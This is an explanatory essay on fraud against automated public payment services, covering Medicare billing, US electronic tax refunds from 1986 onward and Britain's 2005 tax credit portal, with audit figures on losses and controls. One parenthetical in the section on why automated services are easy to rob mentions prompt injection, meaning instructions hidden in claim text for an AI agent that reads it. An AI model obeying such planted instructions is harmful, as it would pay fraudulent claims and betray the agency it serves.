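# Fraud against rapidly automated public services, and the lessons for AI agents in casework

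## What an automated public payment service is, and what "too fast" can mean

Governments pay out much of their money on request. People claim tax refunds, unemployment benefit, food assistance and emergency loans, and doctors claim for treating patients on public insurance. Clerks used to read and approve these claims one at a time. In an automated public payment service, software takes in each claim, compares it with the rules and sends the money, and staff see only the claims it sets aside. American health insurance made the change early. In *Automation Fosters Health Care Fraud* (1996), the former British detective and Harvard lecturer Malcolm Sparrow expected almost all claims to Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people, to arrive and clear electronically by 2000, the vast majority without human intervention.

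Thieves targeted electronic tax refunds in the early 1990s and pandemic relief in 2020. One explanation for both is that fast automation attracts adversaries before defenders adapt. Agencies have a practical reason to know whether this is true, because they have begun to give claims work to AI agents. These are systems built on a language model that use tools to carry out several steps, such as reading a file, querying a database and drafting a decision. The answer depends on what "fast" refers to, which is easiest to see by following one claim.

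### One claim, five steps

Suppose Dana loses a restaurant job and applies to a state hardship fund that pays $400 a week. The fund follows the same steps as nearly any payment service: application, identity proofing, eligibility check, payment and later review.

Dana would once have handed a paper application across a counter, but can now apply online in ten minutes at any hour. So can a criminal, who can also use a script to send the form a thousand times under a thousand names. *Combating Fraud* (Bagdoyan, 2026), testimony from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit arm of the US Congress, relays one official's account of organised groups that may use AI and bots to file claims seconds or minutes apart. Near the end of the form, Dana ticks a box to declare that the job is gone and that no other income has replaced it. An agency that takes the tick as proof of eligibility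 is relying on self-certification, which Bagdoyan considers insufficient as a fraud control on its own.

The next step is identity proofing, which checks that the applicant is a real person and is who they say they are. Clerks used to do this by comparing the applicant's face with an ID card. Software instead compares a name, birth date and Social Security number with a database, which shows that the details belong to someone but not that this person entered them. An applicant using details from a data breach can therefore pass.

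To check eligibility, software can compare Dana's last wage with employer records in a second, where a clerk would have had to telephone, but only if the agency has those records. One state agency told GAO that state and federal law restricts it from sharing information with other programmes in the same state. Screening is any check before payment, such as this wage match, a request for a payslip or a search for Dana's number in the federal file of deaths. If the restaurant misspelled Dana's surname and the software freezes the claim, Dana is a false positive, an honest claimant wrongly flagged, delayed or refused. A tired clerk makes that mistake now and then, but a bad rule in software repeats it for every claimant who fits the rule.

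Payment has sped up more than any other part of the service, though it has changed least in principle. The money leaves by bank transfer, and nobody signs anything between the decision and the transfer. Sparrow (2011) named this "Electronic Signal In, Electronic Payment Out" in *An e-ripoff of the U.S.*

Months later the fund compares its payments with the wage reports that employers have filed since. If the reports show that Dana never stopped working, the fund asks for its money back. Paying first and trying to recover wrong payments afterwards is called pay and chase. Automation helps find wrong payments but does much less to help recover them. American states identified $5.3 billion of fraudulent unemployment payments between March 2020 and March 2023 and recovered $1.2 billion, according to GAO's *Unemployment Insurance* (2023).

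Paying first can still be a sensible choice. In *Emergency Money*, a study of the pandemic loan scheme for American businesses, the law professor Susan Morse defends "back-end adjustments", in which a government distributes money in an emergency and decides later who may keep it. Recipients can plan for this if they know about it from the start. The method depends on recipients being real and still reachable when the government contacts them about the money.

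### Fraud and improper payments

If Dana made up the lost job, the $400 a week is fraud, which means money obtained by deliberate deception. If Dana really lost the job but misread the form and entered take-home pay where it asked for gross pay, the fund has made an improper payment, but nobody has committed fraud. An improper payment is any payment that an agency should not have made, paid in the wrong amount, or cannot verify. Kociolek (2025) told Congress in *Program Integrity* that all fraudulent payments are improper but not all improper payments are fraudulent.

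Improper payments are not all fraud, though newspapers often report the totals that way. Federal agencies estimated $186 billion of improper payments for fiscal year 2025, according to GAO's *Improper Payments*. That total included $10 billion that people should have received but did not, and $14.3 billion in payments with too little documentation to tell whether they were proper.

In 1994 the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, sent criminal investigators to check a random sample of refund claims based on the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment for low-paid workers. Sparrow reported that they found 38.8% of the claims inflated or entirely unmerited, and classed 19% of all the claims as outright fraud on the most conservative definition. By that definition, about half of the wrong claims were fraud.

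### Why an automated service is easy to rob

Sparrow's account of how thieves exploit such systems is the fullest, and it began with American health insurers. A doctor or clinic sends the insurer a bill with codes for the patient, the diagnosis and the treatment. Software checks that the price is within limits, that the policy covers the treatment and that the treatment suits the diagnosis. Sparrow (2008) pointed out in *Fraud in the U.S. Health-Care System* that none of these checks tests whether the treatment took place. The designers had honest, overworked doctors in mind. Sparrow summarizes the thief's rule as "bill your lies correctly", because a correctly completed bill can pass the checks even if the treatment was invented.

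The software also gives the same answer every time, so if it pays one claim today, it will pay 10,000 like it next week. If it refuses a claim, the thief gets a computer-generated notice explaining the mistake and can correct the claim and send it again. *Fraud Control in the Health Care Industry* (Sparrow, 1998) describes how competent thieves send test claims, keep the combinations of diagnosis, procedure and price that go through without human review, then raise the volume and spread it over many patients and insurers. This is profitable as long as a false claim costs less to send than it brings in on average. In 1988 a New York court convicted the director of a medical centre whose computers had produced false bills, with matching medical charts, for about 12,000 fictitious visits a month.

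It follows that improving the processing can help the thief. Sparrow put it as a motto, that fraud works best when processing systems work perfectly, because quality control makes the answers more uniform. Something also disappears along with the clerks. People reading paper claims noticed absurdities that they were not looking for, such as a run of oddly similar forms, whereas software sets aside only the oddities that somebody thought of in advance. (Where an AI agent reads the claim, a thief can also try hiding instructions to it in the text, a trick known as prompt injection.)

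Sparrow gives the example of a fraudster who buys a list of patient numbers, of which perhaps one in a hundred belongs to somebody dead, deported or in prison. Auditors tell the insurer to reject claims for those patients automatically, and it does. The fraudster is notified that a patient died before the date of treatment, removes that number and collects on the other 99. Sparrow argues that a bill for a dead patient should instead trigger an investigation of whoever sent it, because it may be a sign of a scheme about a hundred times its size. Auditors found $20.6 million of Medicare payments in 1997 for services to people already dead, which at that ratio would mean around $2 billion of false billing. But the one-in-a-hundred figure is an assumption, and Sparrow concedes that there is no empirical evidence for the size of the schemes. Some of the $20.6 million was also error, such as wheelchair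 rentals that nobody had stopped.

Sparrow's fieldwork on health insurance fraud covered eight sites in the 1990s, picked from the insurers with the best reputations for fraud control, and the thieves in it are mostly businesses that send bills. This matters because, as Sparrow noted in 2008, a dishonest patient can cheat on only one account, while a dishonest clinic can bill in the names of thousands. A person claiming a benefit is like the patient, but a person with a file of stolen identities and an online form is like the clinic. Sparrow's argument therefore extends to unemployment benefit or tax credits when one person can claim under many identities, but mostly not where an agency can hold each real person to one claim.

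Speed plays very little part in how this fraud works. Sparrow lists fast payment among the qualities that thieves like, but the attack relies mainly on the service trusting what the form states, giving identical answers and issuing helpful refusals. A service that did all three would be open to the same attack even if it took a month to pay.

### Three kinds of "fast"

People who blame speed for fraud tend to mean one of three different things.

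Some people use "too fast" to describe launch time, the time from the decision to create a service to its first payment. GAO cites the need to set up new unemployment programmes quickly as one reason the risk of fraud was higher in the pandemic. Sparrow, writing about the 2009 economic stimulus, warned that "urgency tends to trump caution".

Others mean by "too fast" that payment time is too short, payment time being the time between a person's claim and the agency sending the money. Bagdoyan reported that state unemployment managers told GAO it is hard to meet federal requirements for prompt payment while also verifying identities.

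The phrase "before defenders adapt" refers to a different problem, the control gap, which is the period in which a service pays claims while the check that would stop a known kind of fraud is missing or not working. Sparrow estimated that committed thieves need at most a few weeks to work around a new control and that the new method spreads across the country within months, while authorities can take years to change the law or the system. These are a practitioner's estimates, not measurements, and in 1996 he had estimated that thieves needed less than a week. If they are even roughly right, a control gap can open in a service that is decades old, whenever thieves find a way around a check that used to work.

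A service can be slow in one of these senses and fast in another. Take two invented grants:

| | Rent grant | Wage grant |
|---|---|---|
| Launch time | 4 years | 6 weeks |
| Payment time | 2 minutes | 21 days |
| Control gap | 40 weeks without an identity check | None: identity check works from the first day |

If thieves send each grant 200 claims a week in stolen names, at $500 a claim, the rent grant, built carefully over four years, loses $100,000 a week, or $4 million in the 40 weeks before its identity check arrives. The wage grant, built in six weeks, loses nothing to this scheme if its identity check catches every such claim, and a fraction of the $4 million if it catches most. Without that check for 40 weeks, the wage grant would also lose $4 million, even though it would still take three weeks to pay.

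In practice the three push on one another. A short launch leaves less time to build the check, so it tends to lengthen the control gap. A short payment time leaves less room for a person to look before the money goes, and it speeds up the thief's education: someone who tries ten versions of a false claim one after another gets through them in 20 minutes at the rent grant and in 30 weeks at the wage grant. (A thief who sends all ten at once has the answer from the wage grant in 21 days, so slow payment delays the lesson without preventing it.)

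A service can pay quickly and still have controls. Sparrow proposed that every claim should run some risk of random selection for human review, perhaps as low as 1% but never zero, and that the reviewer should contact someone outside the claim who would know the truth. At a 1% rate, the other 99% of claims could be paid at full speed, and a thief who sent 300 false claims would have only about a 5% chance (0.99^300) of avoiding review entirely. In benefits, however, catching one false claim may not expose the others. A clinic's false bills all carry the clinic's number, so the payer can freeze the rest after discovering one. But 300 claims in 300 stolen names may have nothing obvious in common, and the agency has to find the link through a shared bank account or device.

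### Where fraud totals come from

Testing any of this against real cases requires loss figures, which can differ by a factor of twenty for the same programme. Because thieves do not report what they take, every total depends on the method used to estimate it, and each method captures a different part of the fraud.

The smallest fraud figures include only cases that a court or similar body has decided, so they leave out settlements and undetected fraud. By this measure, federal agencies reported $4.41 billion to $7.31 billion of confirmed fraud a year for fiscal years 2018 to 2022, according to GAO's *Fraud Risk Management* (2024). The reporting is also patchy. For 2021, the Defense Department reported no confirmed fraud, while its own inspector general reported at least $1.1 billion to a different body.

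Another approach is to count claims that carry a warning sign, such as a dead person's Social Security number. This is inexpensive and covers every claim, but it also counts honest typing errors and misses thieves who use a stolen identity that raises no warning sign. The estimate also depends on which signs are chosen and how strongly each one indicates fraud. The Small Business Administration put likely fraud in its pandemic programmes at $36 billion, while its inspector general, using a different approach, estimated $200 billion in potentially fraudulent loans, as Kociolek noted.

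To estimate fraud more thoroughly, investigators examine a random sample of claims closely and scale up the result, as the IRS did in 1994. For pandemic unemployment benefits, GAO combined a sample with statistical estimates for what the sample could not settle. It estimated that fraud totaled $100 billion to $135 billion, or 11% to 15% of all the money paid. That is roughly 19 to 25 times the $5.3 billion that the states had identified. The Labor Department objected that GAO's figure was probably too high. GAO stood by its estimate but wrote that nobody will ever know the full extent of the fraud with certainty.

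GAO used a simulation to estimate fraud across the whole federal government. It combined data on decided cases and suspected fraud with assumptions about undetected fraud, and ran the model many times with different values for the uncertain parts. The middle 90% of the results ranged from $233 billion to $521 billion a year, or 3% to 7% of federal obligations. The White House budget office disagreed with the estimate, and GAO warns against applying the percentages to any single agency or programme. The upper end is far above the $186 billion of improper payments reported for 2025. This is possible even if every fraudulent payment is also improper, because the $186 billion covers only 64 programmes and the audits behind it were not designed to find fraud.

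A weak audit can mislead even when its sample is random. From 1996 the inspector general responsible for Medicare drew a random sample of paid claims each year, asked doctors and suppliers to mail in their medical records, and assumed that the records were genuine. The measured rate of overpayment fell from 14% in 1996 to 6.3% in 2002, and the Clinton administration claimed to have halved the problem. Sparrow offered two other explanations for the fall. Automation may simply have removed clerical errors, or thieves may have learned that they could pass the audit by mailing in forged records.

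## Electronic tax filing in the United States, 1986 to the 2010s

American tax refunds are a good first case because for years the IRS paid the same kind of claim by both a slow route and a fast one. Employers withhold income tax from wages during the year. Early the next year, workers file a tax return with the IRS, and those who paid too much or qualify for a credit such as the Earned Income Tax Credit get a refund. As evidence of wages, the employer fills in Form W-2 with what it paid the worker and how much tax it withheld. The worker files one copy with the return, and the employer sends another to the Social Security Administration, which passes the figures to the IRS. A thief can easily invent the worker's copy, so the obvious check is to compare it with the employer's, but until 2017 the IRS paid most refunds before it could do that.

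### A four-year pilot

Electronic filing started small and took four years to reach the whole country. In 1986 five tax preparers in Cincinnati, Phoenix and Raleigh-Durham sent in 25,000 returns, according to an IRS history of the programme (2011). An IRS employee had to plug the telephone into a modem for each transmission. The IRS received 78,000 electronic returns in 1987, 583,000 in 1988 and 1.1 million in 1989. It opened the service nationwide in 1990 and received 4.2 million that year.

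The pilot did not prevent the fraud that followed, mainly because the IRS used it to test whether the technology worked, what it would cost, and whether preparers and taxpayers would accept it. GAO's *ADP Modernization* (1989) urged the IRS to validate its design before choosing a national system, but its recommendations dealt with paperwork, returns on which people owed tax, costs and contracts, not fraud. *IRS Automation* (1994), Hinchman's Senate testimony for GAO, reported that the IRS had not built in adequate checks on the validity of returns when the service went live. The IRS added checks later, as the need became apparent.

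A small pilot is also unlikely to encounter much fraud. One official recalled that so few preparers took part in the early days that a paper list of them fit in a desk drawer. The IRS detected 411 fraudulent electronic returns in 1990, the first year electronic filing was available nationwide, and 5,746 in 1991.

By then almost the whole IRS project office for electronic filing was working on marketing, including a promotional video, and the agency was aiming for 80 million electronic returns a year by 2001. In *Tax Administration*, also testimony for GAO, Stathis (1994) complained that the IRS had often seemed more interested in expanding electronic filing than in understanding its risks, and that it had added controls every year without fully understanding the problem.

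### Refund loans

Taxpayers liked electronic filing because it was fast. GAO reported in 1993 that the IRS could generally issue a refund on an electronic return in two to three weeks, about half the time a paper return took. For a fee of roughly $44 to $64, a customer could also borrow against the refund from a bank and have the cash within 24 hours of filing. The IRS later paid the refund straight to the bank. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Low-Income Filers Waiting Longer for Refunds*, 70% of electronic filers took one of these refund anticipation loans. Preparers considered the loans the main driver of electronic filing's growth.

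Banks could lend this freely because the IRS helped them. When a return arrived, the IRS searched government records for debts it would have to deduct from the refund, such as back taxes or unpaid child support. If it found none, it sent the preparer a signal called the direct deposit indicator, and the bank knew the refund was coming. Fewer than 1% of borrowers defaulted.

But the signal covered only debts. Nobody had checked the wages on the return against anything the employer had reported, so a thief with an invented W-2 could get the signal, collect the bank's money the next day and disappear. In 1991 a federal grand jury indicted two men from Orange County, California, who had allegedly given false W-2s to three tax preparers to obtain about $22,000 in refund loans.

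### Two days to stop a refund

The IRS often had as little as two days to investigate and stop a false refund on an electronic return, compared with four to eight weeks on a paper return, according to the Los Angeles Times' *IRS Loses Millions in Fraud With Electronic Tax Filing*. Most of the screening was manual. A computer flagged suspicious returns for analysts to read, but its criteria were so broad that the analysts could not keep up. Of about 3 million returns that the IRS reviewed in 1993, fewer than 1% proved fraudulent.

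Preparers were supposed to mail the taxpayer's signature and W-2s within a day of sending the return. These documents might have helped detect fraud, but they often arrived after the IRS had sent the refund, and some never arrived. GAO's *Tax Administration* (1992) recommended several new controls, including holding each refund until the signature arrived. According to GAO, the IRS rejected that one because it would "defeat the purpose of electronic filing". GAO also wanted preparers to ask each customer for two pieces of identification. The IRS agreed, then made the step voluntary because it lacked the staff to monitor it.

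Hinchman told the Senate that thieves were committing the same kind of fraud on paper and electronic returns, typically with invented W-2s. The IRS lacked the employers' figures in both cases. A comparison between them therefore comes close to isolating payment time. The counts and dollar amounts behind this table come from GAO's *The 1995 Tax Filing Season* (1995):

| Year | Fraudulent paper returns found | Fraudulent electronic returns found | Share of paper money stopped | Share of electronic money stopped | Electronic money paid out |
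|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 5,302 | 411 | 93% | 42% | $0.7 million |
| 1991 | 5,422 | 5,746 | 95% | 24% | $8.1 million |
| 1992 | 12,244 | 12,725 | 93% | 67% | $11.1 million |
| 1993 | 51,883 | 25,957 | 88% | 54% | $24.9 million |
| 1994 | 44,137 | 33,644 | 90% | 51% | $33.9 million |
| 1995 (to September) | 31,830 | 27,411 | 85% | 37% | $36.8 million |

In all six years, the IRS stopped a much larger share of the false refunds claimed on paper than of those claimed electronically. The figures include only fraud that the IRS found, and it may never have noticed many of the paper refunds that it failed to stop in time. They also slightly overstate its success, because its internal auditors estimated that about $3 million of the electronic refunds it reported stopping in 1993 had been paid. Still, the gap is good evidence that a short payment time costs money when people do the checking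 by hand.

### Was it more fraud or better detection?

In the first ten months of 1993 the IRS identified 25,633 fraudulent electronic returns, 105% more than the 12,488 in the same months of 1992. These returns claimed about $53 million. Electronic filing as a whole grew by only 13% that year, so volume cannot explain the increase. The amount the IRS paid out on electronic returns before identifying them as fraudulent also rose, from $6.3 million in the first seven months of 1991 to $8.5 million in the same months of 1992.

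The IRS also hired more fraud detection staff in 1992, which GAO thought had probably contributed to that year's rise in detected fraud. In 1994 Hinchman said it was unclear how much of the growth came from more fraud and how much from better detection.

Between 1992 and 1993, the number of fraudulent paper returns that the IRS found more than quadrupled, although paper filing had become no faster or easier. Better detection probably explains much of the increase, and it would have raised the electronic count too. Some of the increase may instead reflect fraud common to both filing methods, such as false claims for the Earned Income Tax Credit, which featured in about 90% of the refund fraud cases that the IRS identified in 1994. From 1990 to 1991, by contrast, detected paper fraud hardly changed while detected electronic fraud rose fourteenfold. This suggests that thieves were moving to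 the new service, unless the IRS had begun to examine electronic returns more closely.

Both counts were small compared with the likely total. At the 19% fraud rate in the IRS's 1994 sample, one million claims based on the credit would include 190,000 frauds, more than twice the 77,781 the IRS found on all returns that year.

### The 1995 crackdown

After pressure from GAO, Congress and a Treasury task force, the IRS tightened its controls for the 1995 filing season, starting with the electronic filing system. The system had previously checked for only some problems with Social Security numbers, but now it rejected any return with a number that was missing, invalid or already used that year. These checks found 4.1 million such problems, according to GAO's *IRS Efforts to Control Fraud in 1995* (1996), but nobody knows how many were fraud and how many were typing errors.

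The IRS followed up on 395 returns that the system had rejected because of a duplicate number. In 45% of the cases the taxpayer filed again without the number, and in 10% the taxpayer changed it. But in 29% the taxpayer sent in a paper return with the same number and got the refund. The group was too small and unrepresentative to generalize from, but these cases show that taxpayers could get around a check on electronic returns if paper returns were not checked the same way.

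The IRS next required new preparers who wanted to file electronically to pass a fingerprint check ($18) and a credit check ($2), although accountants and lawyers did not have to give fingerprints. The agency's internal auditors judged the checks effective at keeping out questionable applicants. The IRS also stopped sending lenders the direct deposit indicator. The head of its refund fraud office considered this one of the most effective steps of the year, though GAO thought it impossible to measure the effect.

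The most disruptive step was to hold refunds. The IRS delayed all or part of more than 7 million of them, about one in ten, for up to eight weeks. About 3 million were on paper returns with a missing or invalid Social Security number for a child or other dependant. The other 4.1 million had no such problem, but the IRS held them because they included large claims for the Earned Income Tax Credit and it wanted time to look for fraud and duplicate numbers. It then released almost all of these without checking them.

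The IRS had found far more problems than its staff could handle. Of 3.3 million paper returns with bad numbers for dependants, it investigated about 1 million. The other 2.3 million taxpayers waited several weeks, and the IRS never told them what was wrong, so they could make the same mistake the next year. By the end of 1995 the IRS had closed about 800,000 of its investigations. Of these, 59% were false positives, in which the taxpayer proved the claim and nothing changed. The rest produced about $530 million in corrections, or roughly $1,600 a case.

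The new checks were also rushed. Internal auditors found that faulty programs had released millions of dollars in refunds that the IRS meant to hold and had mistakenly delayed others. They blamed a lack of time to design and test the programs.

#### What it cost honest filers

The delays hurt people on low incomes most, because the credit is meant for them. A school cafeteria worker in Baltimore filed in the second week of January, expected the refund in three weeks, and was still waiting two months later. Another taxpayer, whose refund came five weeks late, went without a stove. Refund loans became two or three times as expensive, and two of the biggest lenders left the business. When the IRS began sending the credit separately by cheque, the remaining lenders stopped lending against it.

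The IRS had given taxpayers little warning that refunds might be delayed. In its instructions, it promised refunds within 21 days for a complete and accurate electronic return and 40 days for a paper one. Its internal auditors had objected in December 1994 to keeping the delays quiet. GAO saw no harm in telling people that the refund on a correct return might still be delayed, and the auditors thought that publicity might also have deterred some fraud. *IRS Fraud Crackdown Slowing Refunds, Investigators Say*, in the Los Angeles Times, reported that IRS Commissioner Margaret Milner Richardson apologised for the delays but defended the crackdown. The IRS later reported an average wait of 36 days for paper refunds, the same as in 1994, but it had left every delayed refund out of the calculation.

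Electronic filing fell by 17.5%, from 13.5 million returns to 11.1 million. The IRS attributed the drop to its own measures against fraud, especially ending the indicator.

#### Whether it worked

Taxpayers claimed about 1.9 million fewer dependants in 1995 than in 1994. Families with children made about 2.2 million fewer claims for the Earned Income Tax Credit than the IRS had expected. GAO interpreted these figures as showing a significant deterrent effect, and they are the best evidence that the crackdown saved money. Some honest people may also have given up on claims they could not document in time.

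The evidence on organised fraud is weaker. In the first nine months of 1995 the IRS found 16% fewer fraudulent electronic returns than in the same months of 1994. But it also received 17.5% fewer electronic returns, so the rate stayed at about 2.4 per thousand. The share of electronic fraud money that the IRS stopped fell from 53% to 37%. IRS officials believed that the filters and the publicity had deterred thieves, but some of the staff who detected fraud pointed to problems with the new procedures.

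In 1998 Congress set a goal of 80% electronic filing, and a year later the IRS (1999) brought back the direct deposit indicator, now called the debt indicator, for firms that agreed to screen returns and report suspicious ones. Nearly 9 million taxpayers paid more than $900 million in fees for refund loans in 2007, according to ABC7 Chicago's *IRS to end release of taxpayer debt information*. The IRS (2010) withdrew the indicator again starting with the 2011 season, saying that it could now deliver a refund in ten days and that nobody needed the indicator.

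### Stolen identities and late wage reports

By 2011 Americans were filing more than 100 million returns a year electronically. Since 2002 they had been able to sign with a personal identification number, and since 2003 most could file from home with free software. A thief could therefore file without using a preparer, so the fingerprint checks no longer helped much. The Social Security filters did not help either when the thief had a real person's details. If the thief filed first, the system would reject the victim's return as the duplicate.

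A thief who filed in late January under a stolen name, with an invented W-2, could receive a refund within about ten days. GAO's *Identity Theft* (2014) explained that employers had until the end of February to send in W-2s on paper, or the end of March to send them electronically, and that the IRS began comparing them with tax returns in July, about five months after the thief had been paid. Pay and chase was of little use against this fraud because the only name on the return was the victim's.

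The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), the official watchdog of the IRS, reported in *Billions of Dollars in Identity-Theft-Related Tax Refund Fraud Go Undetected* (2012) that the IRS had detected about 940,000 fraudulent returns claiming $6.5 billion in the 2011 season. According to Lederman's *IRS missing billions in ID theft* (2012), the auditors estimated that the IRS had missed another 1.5 million and paid out more than $5 billion on them, and that it could lose a further $21 billion over five years. That forecast looks too high, since a follow-up audit put the next year's loss at $3.6 billion, according to Government Executive's *Identity Theft Still Costs the IRS Billions* (2013).

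The IRS later began to publish its own estimates of the money paid to identity thieves, though its methods changed over time. The estimates were $5.2 billion for the 2013 season, $3.1 billion for 2014 and at least $1.68 billion for 2016. Most of the fall came from fewer attempts. The attempted fraud that the IRS could detect or estimate fell from about $29 billion in 2013 to $12 billion in 2016, while the share that got through fell from 18% to 14%. When the IRS doubted a return, it asked questions that only the real taxpayer should be able to answer. Thieves learned to pass this check too, and GAO cited an IRS estimate that about 7,200 fraudulent returns got through it in 2015.

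### Checking wages before paying

GAO had recommended in 1992 that the IRS work toward comparing electronic returns with employers' wage data. The control gap lasted until 2017, partly because closing it required employers to report sooner, the Social Security Administration to pass the data on, and Congress to change the deadline. Congress did so in the Protecting Americans from Tax Hikes Act of 2015. From 2017, employers had to send in W-2s by 31 January, and the IRS had to hold refunds until 15 February for anyone claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit or the Additional Child Tax Credit, a similar payment for low-income families with children.

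By mid-February 2017 the IRS had received more than 214 million W-2s, over twice as many as at the same point in 2016. It held 13.4 million returns under the new rule. According to GAO's *Tax Fraud and Noncompliance* (2018), the IRS could confirm the wages on 35% of them and could not check 58%, mostly because the W-2 had not reached its systems. About 260,000 employers reported late, and Social Security did not begin to pass on the 23 million paper W-2s until March. The IRS was also partly at fault, because its database was so old that it could load new W-2s only once a week, although they arrived every day.

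The comparison caught little fraud at first. It flagged about 162,000 held returns as suspicious, but the IRS later cleared 93% of them. The IRS confirmed about 12,000 as fraudulent and saved $65 million. It estimated that it could have saved $533 million by holding the same group of refunds until 1 March, and $895 million by holding everyone's. It had the legal authority to do that but decided against it, citing the strain on the economy, taxpayers and its telephone lines. These estimates help explain why the 1995 delays achieved so little directly. In 1995 the IRS held 4.1 million refunds for weeks but checked almost none of them, whereas in February 2017 it would have had more W-2s to check returns against with each extra week.

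Early wage data also helped honest taxpayers. The IRS used it to clear about 321,000 of the more than 700,000 electronic returns flagged by its fraud filters. In the first nine months of 2017, 208,503 people reported that an identity thief had filed in their name, down 40% from 348,650 a year earlier. IRS officials credited better fraud filters. The wage reports probably contributed, but attempts had been falling for several years before the law took effect, so the law does not explain the whole decline.

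TIGTA's *The IRS Continues to Improve the Detection and Prevention of Individual Identity* (2026) has the latest figures. From the start of 2024 to November 2025, the IRS's identity-theft filters, 76 of them by the 2025 season, flagged 7.5 million returns. The IRS confirmed 329,000 as identity theft and stopped $7 billion in refunds. The $7 billion does not include refunds that thieves still collected.

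About half of the returns that the filters select are legitimate (52% in 2024, down from 55% in 2023). In 2024 that was 2.4 million legitimate returns, or 1.4% of all returns filed. Tightening a filter tends to catch more of them. When the IRS changed its filters in 2024 to counter one new scheme, it selected 263,000 returns of the relevant type instead of 78,000, and the legitimate share rose from 22% to 50%. The IRS argues that a false positive is a smaller burden than a successful theft. After a flagged taxpayer proves their identity, the IRS posts the return within 13 days on average, not counting the time it takes to prove it. Victims whose accounts already contain a thief's return wait about 18 months for the IRS to resolve their case.

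Pension providers and casinos still have until 31 March to report what they paid people. In the 2024 season, the IRS received 15 million of the 20 million returns with pension income before it had the provider's report, and those returns claimed more than $46 billion in refunds. The IRS estimates that an earlier deadline could protect $944 million over ten years. It has agreed to ask the Treasury to seek a change in the law.

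## Online benefit claims in Britain: tax credits and Universal Credit

The IRS responded to electronic fraud by slowing refunds but kept electronic filing open. Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), closed its online service when thieves targeted a similar payment in 2005. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs most British benefits, faced the same kind of fraud in 2019 and kept its online service open.

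Tax credits, which HMRC paid, were cash benefits despite their name. Child Tax Credit and Working Tax Credit began in April 2003 and topped up the income of families with children and of low-paid workers. *The Comptroller and Auditor General's Standard Report* (Bourn, 2006) gives the fullest account of the scheme and the attack on it. John Bourn headed the National Audit Office, which audits the government for Parliament. In 2005–06 HMRC paid £17.3 billion to an average of 5.3 million families. It based each award on the latest income it knew about, paid it, and worked out the correct amount after the tax year had ended. For 2004–05 HMRC overpaid £1.8 billion to two million families. Its own analysis attributed this largely to changes in income and late reporting, so the overpayments were improper but mostly not fraud.

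### What the website asked for

The web portal for claims opened in August 2002, eight months before the scheme itself. A month later the e-envoy, the official responsible for putting government services online, issued mandatory security rules for registering users and confirming who they were. According to the Public Accounts Committee's *Error and Fraud in Tax Credits*, a 2007 report by the MPs who examine government spending, the tax authority did not apply the rules to tax credits and did not look again at the portal's security for three years.

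The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that an online claim required only a National Insurance number (the British counterpart of a Social Security number) and a mother's maiden name, and that the money went to any bank account the applicant chose. Bourn confirmed that HMRC checked identity only against its own records and did not ask for a passport, a bank statement or any other document.

HMRC screened the claims with software that ran 12 basic checks on the claimant's details and then scored each claim against more than 20 signs of risk, such as an undeclared partner or invented childcare costs. Staff reviewed the claims with the highest scores. But the basic checks tested whether the details matched those HMRC already held, so a claim made with a stolen identity could pass them.

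Thieves had plenty of stolen identities. Somebody, probably an insider, had taken DWP payroll data for 2003–04 covering at least 13,000 employees. *The assault on tax credits*, a BBC News report (Scott-Joynt, 2005), said the data included names, addresses, dates of birth and National Insurance numbers. Thieves also obtained the details of 4,300 people at Network Rail, which runs the country's railway tracks. *Senior rail staff were tax fraud victims* (Public Finance, 2006) reported that two of its senior executives were among them. Neither report mentions mothers' maiden names. The thieves may have found those elsewhere, or the portal may have paid claims that gave the wrong name.

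Schneier (2006), in *Identity Theft in the UK*, argued that HMRC should have checked the transaction instead of the person, for instance by confirming that the names on the bank account and the claim matched. That would have stopped a thief from sending fifty people's tax credits to one account. The check would have been less effective in this case, because some DWP staff discovered that criminals had opened bank accounts in their names.

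### From internet cafés to 30,000 claims a week

According to Scott-Joynt, fraudsters were sending multiple claims from internet cafés about two years before the portal closed, using false or stolen identities and children who did not exist. HMRC noticed the problem at the end of 2004 and thought its existing checks could handle it. From April 2005 those checks picked out a growing number of claims that looked like organised fraud. HMRC started counting them weekly in May and told ministers in June, but still advised that its controls were sufficient.

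Until August the portal received fewer than 10,000 claims a week. By November it was receiving about 30,000. In October, officials from HMRC and DWP began to discuss closing it. Late in November, HMRC learned from DWP that criminals held large numbers of stolen identities, and it closed the portal on 2 December 2005.

Dawn Primarolo, the minister in charge, told MPs in February 2006 that the department had decided to close the portal after it began to suspect organised identity fraud in November. The Register's *Primarolo 'misled' MPs on e-portal fraud* (2006) reported that the opposition MP David Laws accused her of misleading Parliament, because an earlier written answer had dated the detection of organised fraud to June. Bourn's dates support Laws on when the department knew about organised fraud in general. But the department did learn of the stolen identities in November, so Primarolo's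 account may have been true of that particular attack.

The checks failed in a specific way that autumn. HMRC moved much of its compliance staff to suspected organised fraud, but there were more high-risk claims than they could examine. A high-risk claim that nobody had time to examine went into payment, and staff reviewed it afterwards. A thief who sent enough claims could therefore get some of them paid simply by filling the queue. (The IRS's refund analysts had fallen behind in much the same way in the early 1990s.)

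### A loss that grew from £15 million to £131 million

On 14 December 2005 HMRC's chairman, David Varney, told MPs that the department had found at least £15 million of organised fraud so far that year, including 1,500 cases that used the details of DWP staff. When the portal closed, press reports had mentioned up to £30 million of false claims. In January 2006 the government put the amount stolen through the portal at £2.7 million, according to Computing's *Paymaster general accused of misleading MPs*, but that figure presumably covered only part of the attack.

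The July 2006 figures were much larger. By then HMRC had searched the year's portal claims for ones that resembled the known frauds. It estimated that thieves had made 62,000 false claims through the portal in late 2005 and that 33,000 had succeeded, at a cost of about £55 million, or nearly £1,700 per successful claim. Across all organised tax credit fraud, on paper and online, it had identified £131 million of incorrect payments in 2005–06.

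Part of the growth came from a broader count, but much of it came from closer investigation. The figure for organised fraud against the whole scheme in the same financial year rose from £15 million to £131 million. The later figure still depends on how closely the frauds HMRC missed resembled the ones it had found. The method could also catch honest people, because between 5,000 and 6,000 genuine claims had the same characteristics as the fraudulent ones.

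The stolen staff records attracted most of the publicity but accounted for a minority of the losses. Thieves made about 13,000 claims in the names of DWP and Network Rail staff, of which 7,000 succeeded, costing around £10 million. Their success rate of 54% was almost the same as the 53% for all other portal claims, so any sufficiently complete identity seems to have worked about as well as a staff member's. HMRC found no evidence that the other claims relied on data stolen systematically from any one employer.

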